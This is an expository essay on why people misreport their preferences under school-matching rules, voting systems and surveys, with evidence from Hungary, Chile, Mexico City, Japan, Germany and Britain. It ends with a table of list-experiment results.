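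The share of misreports that are payoff-relevant depends heavily on how much funding is available. The Israeli match awarded only 60 funded positions in two years, so most people who failed to ask for one would not have got it anyway. In Hungary, 64% of admitted students received a waiver. Hungarians who didn't ask for funding were therefore more likely to miss out on it as a result, even if they understood the mechanism at least as well as the Israelis did.

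### When untruthful lists produce the right outcome

If most misreports are harmless, a match may work almost as well as it would with honest applicants. Artemov, Che and He prove a version of this claim for large markets in *Stable Matching with Mistaken Agents* (2023).

Their argument starts from admission cutoffs. A college's cutoff is the lowest score among the applicants it admits, and a college is feasible for an applicant if her score reaches the cutoff. An assignment is stable if everyone gets her favourite feasible college, which also means that nobody has justified envy. Suppose an applicant prefers colleges 1, 2, 3 and 4 in that order, and her score is too low for college 1 but high enough for the rest. She can submit 65 different lists, including a blank one. Of these, 21 get her into college 2, such as 2-1-4-3 and 2-4-3, because she only has to rank college 2 above colleges 3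 and 4.

In practice she doesn't know the cutoffs exactly, so most of those lists carry some risk. Artemov and colleagues allow for mistakes as long as this risk becomes small as the market grows. In what they call a robust equilibrium, for any ε greater than zero, once the market is large enough, every applicant's expected payoff from her strategy is within ε of the best she could achieve. They prove two results about such equilibria.

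1. Almost every applicant may submit an untruthful list. In a large market the cutoffs are predictable, so only people with scores close to a cutoff need to be careful.
2. The share of applicants who get their favourite feasible college nevertheless approaches 100% as the market grows, and almost everyone gets the same place as she would if all applicants were honest.

The second result doesn't follow from the assumption that nobody loses much. In the earlier example, Hal would lose nothing by listing only school C, but this misreport would let Gil and Ida swap schools. Hal would then have justified envy of Ida, so the assignment would no longer be stable.

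A larger market alone does not solve this problem, because a thousand copies of each student could end up in the same position. Artemov and colleagues therefore also require a wide variety of preferences and scores, and at least a small chance that each applicant is truthful. Under these conditions, one person's list hardly affects the cutoffs, and long chains of displacement like the one that Hal's honest list sets off become unlikely.

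Researchers can therefore simulate deferred acceptance as if everyone were truthful, but they can't read preferences directly from the lists. In the simulations of a reform, assuming that applicants preferred every listed college to every unlisted one led to prediction errors for 25% of applicants. Li and Mourifié (2025) have since developed a way to predict outcomes under deferred acceptance without fully specifying students' preferences or their beliefs about admission.

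### Small chances of large losses

Critics reply that a misreport can be a serious mistake even if it is harmless in most cases. *Loss aversion in strategy-proof school-choice mechanisms* (2022) makes this point using an earlier estimate from Hungary that obvious misrepresentations cost an average of $347 to $738 each, including those that cost nothing. The published figures imply an average of roughly $800 to $1,200, based on a 12.3% to 18.7% chance of losing $6,600. Listing the funded version was free, so it was worth doing even for a one-in-a-thousand chance of funding.

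The average shows that at least some Hungarian applicants ignored more than a negligible chance of a waiver. It doesn't show what any one applicant risked, because it combines people who had no hope of a waiver with others who had a good chance. Some applicants must have badly underestimated their chances, which robust equilibrium rules out in a large enough market.

The theory also assumes that applicants know their scores when they apply. This fits Victoria, where applicants could revise their lists after the results came out. Hungarian school leavers choose their programmes in February and sit their final exams in May and June. They can reorder or shorten their lists in July, but they can't add a waiver they left out. Israeli applicants don't know how the programmes have ranked them. The results also don't cover school systems that break ties by lottery after families apply, because families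 can't know in advance that a school won't admit their child.

The theory is more reliable as a prediction of the overall assignment. In Hungary, between 1.4% and 2.1% of all applicants lost a waiver through an obvious misrepresentation, and in Victoria at most 0.7% got a different place. An economist forecasting enrolment could reasonably ignore errors this small, but an adviser helping a student with her application would still need to consider them.

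## Applicants who left out their favourite school in Mexico City and Chile

The scholarship studies can only detect misreports by people who list an unfunded place. To find misreports among all the applicants in a match, researchers have to ask applicants what they want and compare the answers with the lists they submitted, as Kapor and colleagues did with 417 households in New Haven. Economists have made the same comparison for tens of thousands of applicants in Mexico City and Chile. Both places use mechanisms that would be strategyproof without their limit on list length, and few applicants reach that limit.

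The results depend heavily on the survey question. In Mexico City, the question was about universities, although the applicants were ranking high schools. In Chile, it was about the programmes that applicants were ranking, but many people misread it.

### Mexico City: choosing before the exam

Teenagers in Mexico City apply to public high schools through a serial dictatorship. They list up to 20 options in March and sit an exam in June, and the highest scorers choose first. Fourteen of the schools belong to the National Autonomous University of Mexico (UNAM), the country's most prestigious university.

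*Self-Selection in School Choice* (Chen and Pereyra, 2016) studied Mexico City's 2010 high school match. The application form came with a questionnaire that asked students which type of university they would like to attend, and Chen and Pereyra assumed that anyone who answered UNAM also preferred a UNAM high school to any other. UNAM gives priority to students from its own high schools. In 2009–10 it admitted 87% of applicants from those schools, compared with 15% of applicants from other schools.

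Of the 134,706 students who answered UNAM, 30,308 (22%) ranked a different kind of school first. The limit of 20 options doesn't explain this, because these students listed nine on average and only 2.5% of them listed all 20.

Some of them were probably telling the truth. A student may hope to attend UNAM one day but prefer a high school near home, or one that also teaches a trade. Those who put another school first lived 14 km from the nearest UNAM school on average, compared with 9 km for the rest. Chen and Pereyra consider distance a minor influence because in their fullest model each extra kilometre adds only 0.6 percentage points to the chance of ranking another school first. But that model controls for how many of a student's schoolmates did the same, and schoolmates tend to live in the same area. Without the controls for secondary schools, the effect is 1.2 points per kilometre, or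 about 7 points for the difference in average distance between the two groups.

The method also misses some misreports. A student who put her second-favourite UNAM school first counts as truthful, and students who named another university aren't in the sample. The true rate could therefore be higher or lower than 22%.

Students with low grades were more likely to avoid UNAM schools. So were students from low-income families, by about 8 percentage points compared with students from high-income families who had the same grades and other characteristics. The official instructions may have contributed. Applicants in the Israeli and American matches were told to ignore their chances, but those in Mexico City were told to be "very conscious and objective about your likely performance" in the exam.

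### When leaving out a favourite costs nothing

Suppose a student has left her favourite school off her list. Let p be her true chance of admission there and u the value she puts on it. Let V be the average value of what the rest of her list would bring her in the cases where the favourite would admit her. Adding the favourite at the top changes her expected result by

p(u − V).

Because the school is her favourite, u is larger than V, so the gain from listing it is zero only if p is zero. If p is 10%, u is 10 and V is 6, leaving the school out lowers her expected payoff by 0.4. If she wrongly believes that p is zero, she sees no reason to list the school and loses the 0.4 without knowing it.

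Chen and Pereyra prove a related result for serial dictatorship. If every student thinks that any exam ranking and any set of lists from the other students is possible, however unlikely, then the only equilibrium is for everyone to be honest. A student should list her favourite school first because she might come top in the exam and get her first choice. Her turn might also come just after her favourite has filled up, so she should list her true second choice next, and so on down the list. Under this theory, a student would leave out her favourite only if she were sure she had no chance of getting in.

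Chen and Pereyra used the exam scores to see how many students were wrong about their chances. The least selective UNAM school admitted students with 74 points out of 128. About 23% of the students who had ranked another school first scored at least that much, so they could have had a UNAM place. But nobody knows which UNAM school each of them wanted. Only 7% reached the average cutoff of the UNAM schools, and 1.5% reached the highest.

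These figures are based on hindsight, so they leave out students who gave up a real chance and then scored below 74. There were probably many such students, because they applied about three months before the exam, when few could have been certain of failing.

Wealthier students who skipped UNAM schools were more likely than low-income students to have been wrong about their chances (42% compared with 17%), but fewer wealthier students skipped these schools. These differences roughly cancel out, so in each income group about 4% to 5% of the students who wanted UNAM missed a place they had the score for. Because poorer students held fewer UNAM places, correcting the mistakes would help them proportionally more. In a simulation by Chen and Pereyra, the number of low-income students at UNAM schools rose by 3.6% to 5.2%, depending on how the simulation treated students who hadn't reported their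 income.

Giving students better information about their own ability also changes where they go to school. In *Perceived Ability and School Choices*, Bobba, Frisancho and Pariguana (2024) gave some applicants in Mexico City feedback on their academic performance. Students' skills were then a better match for their type of high school, and completion rates three years later were higher.

### Chile: choosing after the exam

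College applicants in Chile already know their scores when they apply, so they should be better at judging which programmes are out of reach. They rank programmes, such as law at a particular university, under a version of deferred acceptance. Until 2023 they could list up to ten, and nearly 90% listed fewer.

In *College Application Mistakes and the Design of Information Policies at Scale*, Larroucau, Rios and colleagues (2026) surveyed applicants after the application deadline but before the results. They asked which programme applicants would have applied to if admission did not depend on their test scores or school grades. In 2020, about a quarter of all applicants completed the survey.

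Some respondents said they had left out the programme they named because it was too expensive or because they would be unlikely to graduate. But a programme that a student would turn down for its cost isn't her favourite. Larroucau and colleagues therefore kept only the 67% of respondents who had listed the programme or had left it out because their chances of admission were low. The table covers those of them who had room left on their lists.

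| What the student did with her favourite | Students | Had some chance of admission | Score was high enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranked it first | 6,235 (60%) | – | – |
| Ranked it lower | 891 (9%) | 197 | 162 |
| Left it out | 3,264 (31%) | 265 | 220 |

The share who ranked their favourite first would fall from 60% to roughly 40% if the excluded respondents were counted. The estimate therefore depends heavily on how people understood one hypothetical question.

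Most of the misreports in the table were harmless. Only 462 students (11% of those who misreported and 4% of the whole group) had any chance at the favourite they had left out or ranked too low. This is a lower bound on mistakes, because the survey asked about only one programme.

Listing a favourite too low, as 891 students did, is harder to justify than leaving it out. Students save a little effort by leaving out a programme they have no hope of getting into, but not by ranking it below another. The 891 were also more likely to have had a real chance of getting into their favourite (22%, compared with 8% of those who left it out). Some of them probably misunderstood the mechanism.

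Larroucau and colleagues attribute the mistakes mainly to pessimism, because students who underestimated their chances of admission made more mistakes. Part of this relationship is automatic, since a student with no chance of admission can't underestimate her chance and, by the study's definition, can't make the mistake. Experiments that change people's beliefs provide better evidence on whether pessimism causes the mistakes.

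### Short lists and the work of finding schools

A student who is pessimistic about her chances may leave out her favourite school, and an optimistic one may leave out a safe option. Adding a safe school at the bottom of a list helps only if every school above it rejects the student. Suppose the safe school is certain to admit her, and she values a place there at 4 and no place at 0. If there is a 40% chance that all the other schools reject her, adding the safe school raises her expected value by 1.6. If she believes the chance is 5%, she expects a gain of only 0.2 and may not bother to find out about the school.

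*Smart Matching Platforms and Heterogeneous Beliefs in Centralized School Choice* (Arteaga, Kapor and colleagues, 2022) argues that many families stop looking for schools too early for this reason. Its evidence comes from Chile's match for primary and secondary schools, which is separate from college admissions. In 2020, 48,929 applicants answered a government survey about their search. While 64% said they knew their first choice well, only 17% said the same of a randomly chosen nearby school. Learning about a school usually meant online research, phone calls or visits.

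The most common reason applicants gave for not listing more schools, cited by 35%, was that they expected to get into one already on their list. Another 30% said there were no other schools around. Applicants who ran some risk of getting no place overestimated their chances of getting one by 32 percentage points on average, and those with almost no chance put theirs at nearly 70%. Only 12% said they would be at least somewhat satisfied with getting no place, compared with 69% for the last school on their list.

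Even under a strategyproof mechanism, families need to know their chances of admission to decide how long to keep looking for schools, though not to rank them.

Distrust can also keep lists short. Rees-Jones and Shorrer quote parents in Denver and New Orleans who feared that a longer list would count against them, although deferred acceptance doesn't penalise long lists. These parents may have known plenty of other schools and judged the competition correctly. A warning about their chances wouldn't address their fear, and might even look like pressure to accept a school they didn't want.

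### Telling applicants their chances

Chile's school platform warns families whose applications have at least a 30% predicted risk of not getting a place. Arteaga and colleagues compared applications just above and just below this threshold, which should otherwise be alike. The warning led 22% of applicants to add schools and reduced these families' risk by an average of 15.5 percentage points, or 58%. In New Haven, which had by then switched to deferred acceptance with a limit on how many schools applicants could list, a similar warning led 14% to add schools and reduced their risk by 42%.

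Messages that encouraged people to add schools but didn't mention their risk had no effect in either place. When people were forced to add schools without being told why, many didn't enrol where they were placed. Families who received the risk warning enrolled as often as others did, which suggests they had added schools they were willing to use.

In the 2022 college admissions round, Larroucau and colleagues ran a randomized experiment with personalized websites. Chile's education ministry emailed a link to 107,663 people who had applied in the first half of the application period and could still change their lists. About 29% opened it. Everyone saw general information about the programmes they had listed. Some also saw past admission cutoffs, and others saw the cutoffs plus alerts about their own chances of admission, such as a red warning beside a programme where the chance was below 1%.

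Among students whose first list would have left them without a place, the alerts raised the share who got one with their final list by 44%, from 2.8% to 4.0%. The alerts also raised the chance of getting a higher-ranked programme by 20%, from 3.3% to 3.9%. Neither result is conclusive, because after a correction for testing several outcomes, chance alone would produce effects this large about one time in ten. Cutoffs without alerts led just as many people to change their lists but did not clearly improve their results.

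Stronger evidence came in 2023, when the ministry offered the websites nationwide and added up-to-date cutoffs for every programme. Randomly chosen students received a WhatsApp message urging them to visit. Among students whose first list would not have got them a place, opening the website because of the message raised the chance of getting one by 3.5 percentage points. Of those who got no message, 6% got a place. These gains need not take places from other applicants, since a fifth of all seats had gone unfilled in the earlier experiment.

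Results elsewhere are mixed. *Replicating at Scale*, by Arteaga, Elacqua and colleagues, found that risk warnings reduced the number of unplaced applicants in Peru. The team's earlier draft (2022) reported only marginal effects in Ecuador, where families didn't get the extra WhatsApp warning. Christopher Neilson worked on all these studies of warnings and runs a company with contracts for Chile's school assignment process, so replications by unconnected researchers would be useful.

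### Reporting preferences that people haven't formed

A list can be a misreport only if the family has preferences to report, and a family that has never heard of a school hasn't decided whether it is better or worse than the others. Almost every list is a misreport if "true preferences" means the ones a family would have after visiting every school. If the term means the preferences the family has now, a list of two schools may be honest and still leave the child without a place.

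People often know little even about the options they list. In the Chilean college surveys, about 15% of students said they knew little or nothing about what graduates of their top-listed programme earned, and over 37% said the same about the last programme on their list. Rees-Jones and Shorrer give "incompletely constructed preferences" as one possible explanation for untruthful lists under strategyproof rules.

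Beliefs about admission can also affect which preferences people form. A student who has always thought medicine was out of reach has little reason to find out whether she would enjoy it. When a researcher asks her in a survey what she would study if grades didn't matter, she may say medicine. The researcher will then record that she left her favourite off her list, even though she may have thought harder about the list than about her survey answer.

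Misreporting is therefore different from making a mistake. A student who leaves out a favourite that would never admit her is misreporting, but she isn't making a mistake. Other students report their preferences honestly but make the mistake of listing programmes whose entry requirements they don't meet. According to *Application Mistakes and Information frictions in College Admissions* (2023), an earlier version of the Chilean college study, the share of applicants who listed at least one such programme rose from 17% to more than 33% in 12 years. About a quarter of those who listed only such programmes could have had a place if they had added programmes they were eligible for.

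## Voting: how many people vote for someone other than their favourite

Every reasonable rule for choosing among three or more candidates sometimes gives voters a good reason to misreport their preferences. Electoral authorities therefore can't remove the incentive, as a school district can by adopting deferred acceptance, which is strategyproof for applicants. In Germany and Britain, most voters who have such a reason still seem to vote for their favourite.

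### The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

The philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite proved this impossibility in papers published in 1973 and 1975. Suppose that each voter may rank the candidates in any order, and that a fixed rule picks one winner from the rankings without using chance. If the rule is strategyproof and at least three candidates could each win under some set of rankings, then the rule is a dictatorship, meaning that one particular voter's first choice always wins, whatever everybody else submits.

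Other rules can be strategyproof if any of these conditions is relaxed. With two candidates, majority rule is strategyproof, because voting for the one you like less can only help that candidate. Drawing one ballot at random and electing its first choice is also strategyproof, though few countries would want to use this rule to choose a government. If all voters' preferences follow a single left-right line, electing the median voter's favourite is strategyproof too. The theorem doesn't apply to deferred acceptance because applicants care only about their own places, while voters may rank the possible winners in any order.

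The theorem proves that for some set of ballots, some voter could gain by misreporting. It doesn't tell us how often such cases arise or whether voters notice them. Under plurality rule, each voter names one candidate and the highest total wins. A single voter can then gain from a misreport only if two candidates other than her favourite are tied for the lead or a vote apart. In Oxford West and Abingdon, which had one of the closest contests of the 2010 British election, the chance of a tie for first place was about 8 in 100,000, according to Eggers and Vivyan (2019), in *Who votes more strategically?*

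### Strategic voters and misaligned votes

A misaligned vote is a vote for someone other than the voter's favourite. A strategic voter would cast one if she thought her favourite had no chance of winning. Suppose that 100 people vote under plurality rule and 80% of each candidate's supporters are strategic.

| Favourite | Second choice | Supporters | Strategic voters | Misaligned votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
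| Price | Nolan | 45 | 36 | 0 |
| Nolan | Price | 40 | 32 | 0 |
| Moss | Nolan | 15 | 12 | 12 |

If everyone expects Moss to come third, her 12 strategic supporters switch to Nolan, who beats Price by 52 votes to 45. The other 68 strategic voters have a favourite who could win, so they vote for that candidate, as sincere voters would. The district therefore has 80 strategic voters but only 12 misaligned votes. If only 5 of the 100 voters had favoured Moss, there would have been 4 misaligned votes, even though the voters were just as strategic.

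A low number of misaligned votes may mean only that few people had a favourite with no real chance of winning. These votes can still change who wins, as Price would have won if everyone had voted sincerely.

### Japan: two estimates from the same election

Kawai and Watanabe (2013), in *Inferring Strategic Voting*, estimated that between 63.4% and 84.9% of voters in Japan were strategic, but that only 1.4% to 4.2% voted for someone other than their favourite. In an earlier draft (Kawai and Watanabe, 2010), the shares were 75.3% to 80.3% and 2.4% to 5.5% of all voters. They also noted there that survey studies had reported rates of "strategic voting" between 3% and 17%, but had measured votes for someone other than the voter's favourite.

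Kawai and Watanabe worked from differences between municipalities in the results of the 2005 general election, without a survey of what voters wanted. They used 175 districts, most of which had three candidates.

1. They compared municipalities within the same district, such as one with many older residents and one with few. Voters there faced the same candidates and the same race, so differences in the results helped to show which kinds of people preferred which party. The main assumption was that nobody votes for their least favourite candidate.
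2. They compared similar municipalities in different districts. If everyone is sincere, two liberal towns should vote alike. If the liberal candidate is hopeless in one district and strong in the other, strategic voters in the first town may move to a centrist. The larger these differences are, the more strategic voters there must be.

The estimates are ranges because nobody observed what voters believed about the race. The model assumes only that voters think a tie involving a stronger candidate is at least as likely as one involving a weaker candidate. Some strategic voters whose favourite placed third may therefore have thought she still had a chance and voted for her. Few people had a hopeless favourite, since the weak candidate was usually a Communist and the party averaged under 8% of the vote where it ran.

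In the draft, Kawai and Watanabe also simulated the election with sincere voters. The governing Liberal Democratic Party lost 20 to 45 of its 131 seats, and the Democratic Party gained 17 to 40. These figures look less reliable than the distinction between the two kinds of count, because the Democrats were the governing party's main rival and a vote for the runner-up isn't wasted. In the model, a Democratic supporter might vote for the governing party for fear of a Communist victory, but it is hard to believe many people had that fear.

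### Germany: two votes on one ballot

German voters reveal more about their preferences because they cast two votes on the same ballot. The list vote goes to a party, and parties receive seats roughly in proportion to their list votes. The candidate vote elects a local representative under plurality rule. A voter usually has good reason to give her list vote to the party she wants to gain a seat, but a candidate vote for someone with no chance of winning is wasted.

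*On the Extent of Strategic Voting* (Spenkuch, 2013) compares list votes with candidate votes in the 2005 and 2009 elections, using results from precincts of about 615 ballots each. Every precinct in a district has the same candidates, so their personal appeal can't explain much of the variation between precincts. Where a party received 100 more list votes, its local candidate received about 99 more candidate votes if she was one of the top two, but only about 65 more if she had no chance of winning. So roughly 35% of the supporters of hopeless candidates did not vote for them.

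Spenkuch had to decide which candidates voters considered hopeless, and more than 25 alternative definitions gave estimates between 28% and 41%. Voters were about three times as likely to desert a hopeless favourite when a candidate from an allied party was still in contention as when they had to choose between two opponents. Desertion was also more common in 2005, when many people saw the election as critical. These patterns would be harder to explain if voters were simply drawn to whichever candidate advertised most. Without any strategic voting, about one district in ten would have had a different winner, although many of the changes would have cancelled out nationally.

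The German 35% is far below the Japanese estimate of 63% to 85%, though both concern willingness to desert. Germans have less to gain from deserting, because the candidate vote usually has little effect on a party's total seats, but they may also desert more readily, since they can still support their favourite party with the list vote. The definitions also differ. A voter who would desert a hopeless candidate but thinks hers still has a chance counts as strategic in the Japanese estimate, but is among the 65% who stayed in the German one.

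Strategic voters may not be a fixed group. *Expressive vs. strategic voters* (Spenkuch, 2018) found that German voters did not divide neatly into sincere and strategic types. Neither the theory that people vote to break ties nor the theory that they vote to express support fitted the main features of the data. The same voter may desert their favourite in one race and stay loyal in another, so the 35% is best read as how often people deserted in those two elections.

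### Britain: who deserts, and when it pays

Eggers and Vivyan asked whether British voters desert in the cases where it would help them. Let u list the value a voter puts on each candidate's victory, and let p(j) list each candidate's chance of winning if she votes for candidate j. Her favourite is candidate 1. Her incentive to vote for someone else is

τ = max p(j)·u − p(1)·u, taking the best j other than 1.

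If τ is positive, a voter can expect a better result from deserting her favourite. Supporters of a third-placed candidate don't always gain by deserting, because it also depends on how much they like the alternatives. In Colne Valley in 2010, the Conservative won and Labour came third, just behind the Liberal Democrats. A Labour supporter who liked the Liberal Democrats almost as much as Labour would have gained by switching to them, but one who disliked them almost as much as the Conservatives would have done better to stay with Labour, which was close enough to have some chance of winning.

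To calculate τ, Eggers and Vivyan used the ratings from 0 to 10 that survey respondents gave the parties in the 2005, 2010 and 2015 elections. They estimated the chances of a tie from the local results and the typical size of forecasting errors.

| | Would gain by deserting | Would not gain |
|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 8,066 | 16,857 |
| Voted for the best alternative to their favourite | 3,124 (38.7%) | 586 (3.5%) |

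About 15% of all respondents voted for the best alternative to their favourite. Another 20% would have gained by doing so but didn't. That is more than eight times as many as switched to the best alternative when it wouldn't help them.

Some of those loyal voters had sensible reasons. A person may value expressing her views, or hope to build up a small party for later elections. Party ratings are also an imperfect guide to which local candidate someone wants to win. Each voter lost almost nothing by staying loyal, since the largest expected gain from switching for anyone in the sample was about 0.0008 points on the ten-point scale. Even so, about half of those with the strongest incentives to switch voted for a party other than their favourite.

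Older and richer people responded more to these incentives. Eggers and Vivyan measured how much more often voters deserted their favourite when they would gain from it than when they would not. The gap was 28 percentage points for voters under 30 and 38 points for those aged 60 or over, and it was 33 points in the lowest third of incomes and 40 points in the highest. Education made little difference in Britain, but in Canada both richer and better-educated voters vote more strategically, according to the Munk School's *New study by Peter Loewen* (2021).

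Older voters in Britain voted strategically more than younger ones, partly because they were more inclined to think that a vote for a small party is thrown away. How accurately people judged the local race did not explain the gaps by age or income. Strategic voting gives older and richer people an advantage, much as the Boston mechanism favoured well-informed parents, but the advantage is small compared with differences in turnout. Eggers and Vivyan calculate that young voters waste about 3 percentage points more of their votes than old voters by responding less to strategic incentives, while the gap in abstention is about 34 points.

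### What voters say about tactical voting

In Britain, tactical voting means backing a party other than your first choice to stop one you dislike more. YouGov's *What is the tactical voting landscape in February 2026?* (2026) describes it as commonplace, but estimates for the 2024 general election differ by a factor of two. The Electoral Reform Society's *A System Out of Step* reports that one in three voters said they had voted tactically instead of for their preferred party, which would be almost ten million people. Best for Britain's *2024 General Election Impact Report* puts the share at 17%, or about five million. Both organisations campaign on the subject, so neither is a disinterested source.

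Estimates of tactical voting depend heavily on what people understand by "tactical". *My election day poll* (Ashcroft, 2024) found that 51% of Liberal Democrat voters gave stopping another party as a reason for their vote. But 57% said they preferred the party's promises to those of other parties, so at least 8% must have given both reasons. Some of these people probably voted for their favourite party and also enjoyed the chance to defeat the Conservatives. Tactical support was much rarer among Conservative supporters, only 6% of whom appeared to favour another party in a June 2024 poll by Verian (2024).

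Self-reports can also miss misaligned votes. When Eggers and Vivyan counted only voters who explained their choice as tactical, they found substantially fewer than when they compared votes with party ratings. Some respondents gave no reason or an ambiguous one, such as dreading a Conservative government. Others said they had voted for the best party, although they had rated a different party higher. Spenkuch cites work by Alvarez and Nagler in which survey design changed the estimated rate by up to a factor of seven.

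Inferring strategy from votes and ratings can detect strategy where there is none. Survey researchers have found that voters abandon small parties about as often under proportional representation as under plurality rule, where they have much more reason to do so. Eggers, Li and Rubenson (2026), in *Strategic voting or confounding?*, tested the usual method on party identification, the party people feel they belong to. Nobody can affect an election by feeling closer to a larger party, so the method should have detected no strategy there, but it did. A more rigorous design reduced the error without removing it.

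People who live where a party is weak may like it less than their answers suggest, so the British 38.7% could include some people who voted for their real favourite. Spenkuch's German estimate is less exposed to this problem, because he compared two votes from the same precincts and found that they matched almost perfectly for candidates who could win.

### Voting rules in the laboratory

In laboratory elections, subjects' pay depends on which candidate wins. Kawai and Watanabe cite experiments from the 1990s by Robert Forsythe and colleagues, in which subjects voted strategically in three-candidate plurality elections, and did so more often when they could see polls or the results of earlier rounds. A voter who wants to abandon a weak candidate has to know which other candidate like-minded voters will choose, and polls help them settle on the same one.

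In their 1996 experiment, Forsythe and colleagues tested approval voting and the Borda count as well as plurality. Under approval voting, a voter ticks as many candidates as she likes, and the candidate with the most ticks wins. Under the Borda count, she ranks the candidates, and they get points according to their position. Most ballots under all three rules fitted some strategic equilibrium, in which each person votes as well as she can given how others vote. Plurality elections tended to become two-way contests, while close three-way races often persisted under the other two rules.

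The share of people who abandon their favourite is a poor measure for comparing these rules. Under approval voting, ticking your favourite can never hurt you, so nobody needs to abandon them. The strategic decision is whether to also tick a second candidate, who might then beat your favourite. A voter can therefore be highly strategic under approval voting without ever abandoning their favourite, which is what counts as a misaligned vote under plurality.

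Karine Van der Straeten and three co-authors compared four voting rules in an experiment published in 2010. Each subject had a position on a left-right line and earned more the closer the winner was to it. Theories of strategic voting predicted ballots well under plurality and approval voting. They predicted ballots poorly in two-round elections, in which the two leading candidates go on to a runoff, and subjects seemed to rely on simple rules of thumb. Subjects mostly voted sincerely under the single transferable vote, which eliminates the weakest candidate and passes her ballots to the next name on each.

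Voters in real elections also desert their favourite less often when there is a runoff. Spenkuch describes a 2011 study by Thomas Fujiwara of mayoral elections in Brazil, where only the larger cities hold runoffs. Third-placed candidates lost more of their supporters under simple plurality. A voter who backs her favourite in the first round of a runoff system can still choose between the two finalists in the second, so she has less reason to vote for someone else in the first. The difference therefore doesn't show that runoffs confuse people.

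### Does complexity protect a voting rule?

The results for the single transferable vote suggest that people may report honestly when they can't work out how to do better. In 1991, John Bartholdi and James Orlin proved that finding a useful misreport under this system is computationally hard (NP-hard), even for someone who knows every other ballot. This result concerns the worst case as the number of candidates grows. With four or five candidates, a computer can try every ranking, and many elections with more candidates may also be easy to manipulate.

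A more practical objection is that voters don't have to work out a tactical vote themselves, because a party or campaign can do it for them. British campaigners already do this on a large scale. Before the 2024 election, one group listed 451 constituencies where it hoped voters would remove the Conservatives, according to UK Election Analysis' *Tactical voting*. Best for Britain reports 6.15 million hits on its advice website and estimates that 43% of voters saw information about tactical voting. Miori and Green's *The Most Disproportionate UK Election* found that tactical voting between Labour and the Liberal Democrats increased where people thought the local race was competitive.

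It is harder to show that the advice caused the votes. One person can account for several website hits, and some visitors had surely already decided to vote tactically. Eggers and Vivyan found that voters whom parties had contacted responded more to strategic incentives, but parties may choose to contact people who already pay attention. UK Election Analysis notes that tactical voting had not stopped the Conservatives from winning the previous four elections.

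Voters can sometimes carry out stranger strategies than voting for their second choice. Spenkuch studied a German by-election in which a party could gain a seat by receiving fewer votes, and estimated that at least 9% of voters behaved strategically. The rest of the country had already voted, so anyone could calculate in advance how additional votes would affect the seats. A voting system's complexity does little to prevent strategic voting when the best strategy is known beforehand and can be explained in a sentence.

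Campaigns face a harder task under the Borda count, because the best misreport depends on what the other side does. Suppose a first choice earns 2 points, a second choice 1 and a third choice 0. Five voters like Price best, then Nolan, then Moss. Another five like Nolan best, then Price, then Moss. The last voter likes Moss best, then Price, then Nolan.

| Ballots | Price | Nolan | Moss | Winner |
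|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone is honest | 16 | 15 | 2 | Price |
| Nolan's supporters put Price last | 11 | 15 | 7 | Nolan |
| Price's supporters also put Nolan last | 11 | 10 | 12 | Moss |

If Nolan's campaign alone tells its supporters to put Price last, Nolan wins. If both campaigns give such advice, Moss wins, though ten of the eleven voters like Moss least. Every voter still ranks her favourite first, so a study of first choices alone would find no misreporting.

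## Surveys and valuation questions

School lists and ballots affect what people get, but most survey answers don't. If a respondent says she would pay £50 a year to protect a wetland, she isn't charged the £50. The question is trivially strategyproof, because she gets the same outcome whatever she answers. But she also has little reason to think hard, and she may want to seem generous.

Economists have tried to encourage honesty with payment rules that make the true answer the most profitable. People often misreport under these rules too, and under one popular rule they misreport more when they know exactly what it pays.

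### Money that nobody collects

Hypothetical bias is the gap between what people say they would pay for something and what they pay when the money is real. Researchers often measure it by offering the same good to two groups, one hypothetically and one for cash, and dividing the first group's average by the second's.

Estimates of how much people overstate their values in surveys vary widely. In a 2001 meta-analysis, John List and Craig Gallet found that people overstated their values by a factor of about three on average. In 2005, James Murphy and colleagues found a median ratio of stated to actual value of 1.35 across 28 studies. In 2020, Jonas Schmidt and Tammo Bijmolt pooled 77 studies of consumer goods and put the average overstatement at 21%.

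Part of the disagreement comes from the choice between a mean and a median. If five studies find ratios of 1.1, 1.2, 1.35, 2 and 10, the median is 1.35 but the mean is 3.1. The type of good probably matters too, because most people know roughly what coffee is worth to them from buying it, but almost no one has experience buying wetlands.

Cash payments are also an imperfect measure of how much people value something. Someone who values the wetland at £50 may donate £5 and hope that others pay the rest. The ratio of her hypothetical payment to her actual one would then be 10, even if her hypothetical answer was honest. Another respondent may exaggerate on purpose because she thinks the survey will persuade the government to protect the wetland at other taxpayers' expense.

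Researchers can warn respondents that people tend to overstate what they would pay, or count a "yes" only from those who say they are certain they would pay. These adjustments may bring stated values closer to actual cash payments, but they can also push them too low. With the second adjustment, the result depends on how certain the researcher requires respondents to be.

### Answers people would rather hide

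People can give false answers to sensitive questions even when they know the truth. Voter turnout is a useful test because answers can be checked against official records. In the American National Election Study of 1952, 74% of respondents said they had voted, while official turnout was 63%. Part of this gap may exist because voters are more willing to answer surveys. However, studies that matched respondents to voting records have concluded that misreporting is a major cause. Some people who misreport may be hiding the truth, and others may be thinking of a different election.

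Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020), in *When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias*, argue that a question's sensitivity distorts an answer only if four conditions hold. The respondent must have someone in mind, who may be herself. She must think that this person could learn or guess her answer, that they would prefer a particular answer, and that giving a different one would have bad consequences for her. A British voter who admits to voting tactically risks very little, for example, while a critic of an authoritarian government may risk prison.

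A list experiment hides each person's answer. After Kenya's 2007 election, interviewers read one group of respondents four statements, such as that politicians had put up posters in their area, and asked how many were true but not which ones. A second group heard the same four statements and a fifth, that they had received money from a party or politician. For a third group, the fifth statement was that they had voted for a party or politician because of such money. Subtracting the first group's average count from the second or third group's estimates the share of people for whom that group's fifth statement is true.

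The average was 1.73 in the first group, 1.93 in the second and 1.96 in the third. This implies that about 20% of respondents received money and 23% voted because of it. The true second figure can't be higher than the first, but each estimate has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. When interviewers asked directly, about as many people admitted receiving money as the list implied, but clearly fewer admitted that it had influenced their vote.

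List experiments protect respondents' privacy but make estimates less precise, because only some respondents hear the sensitive statement and the other statements add noise to their answers. Blair and colleagues calculate that a typical list experiment would need 28,000 people to be as precise as a direct question put to 2,000.

They compared list experiments with direct questions in 264 cases. The table shows how many percentage points higher the direct answers were on average. The article's text misstates some of these averages, but a later *Errata* confirms the figures in the table.

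| Topic | Expected error | Average difference | 95% interval | Studies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support for authoritarian regimes | Overstated | +14 | 7 to 21 | 21 |
| Opposition to authoritarian regimes | Understated | −8 | −16 to 0 | 13 |
| Vote buying | Understated | −8 | −13 to −4 | 19 |
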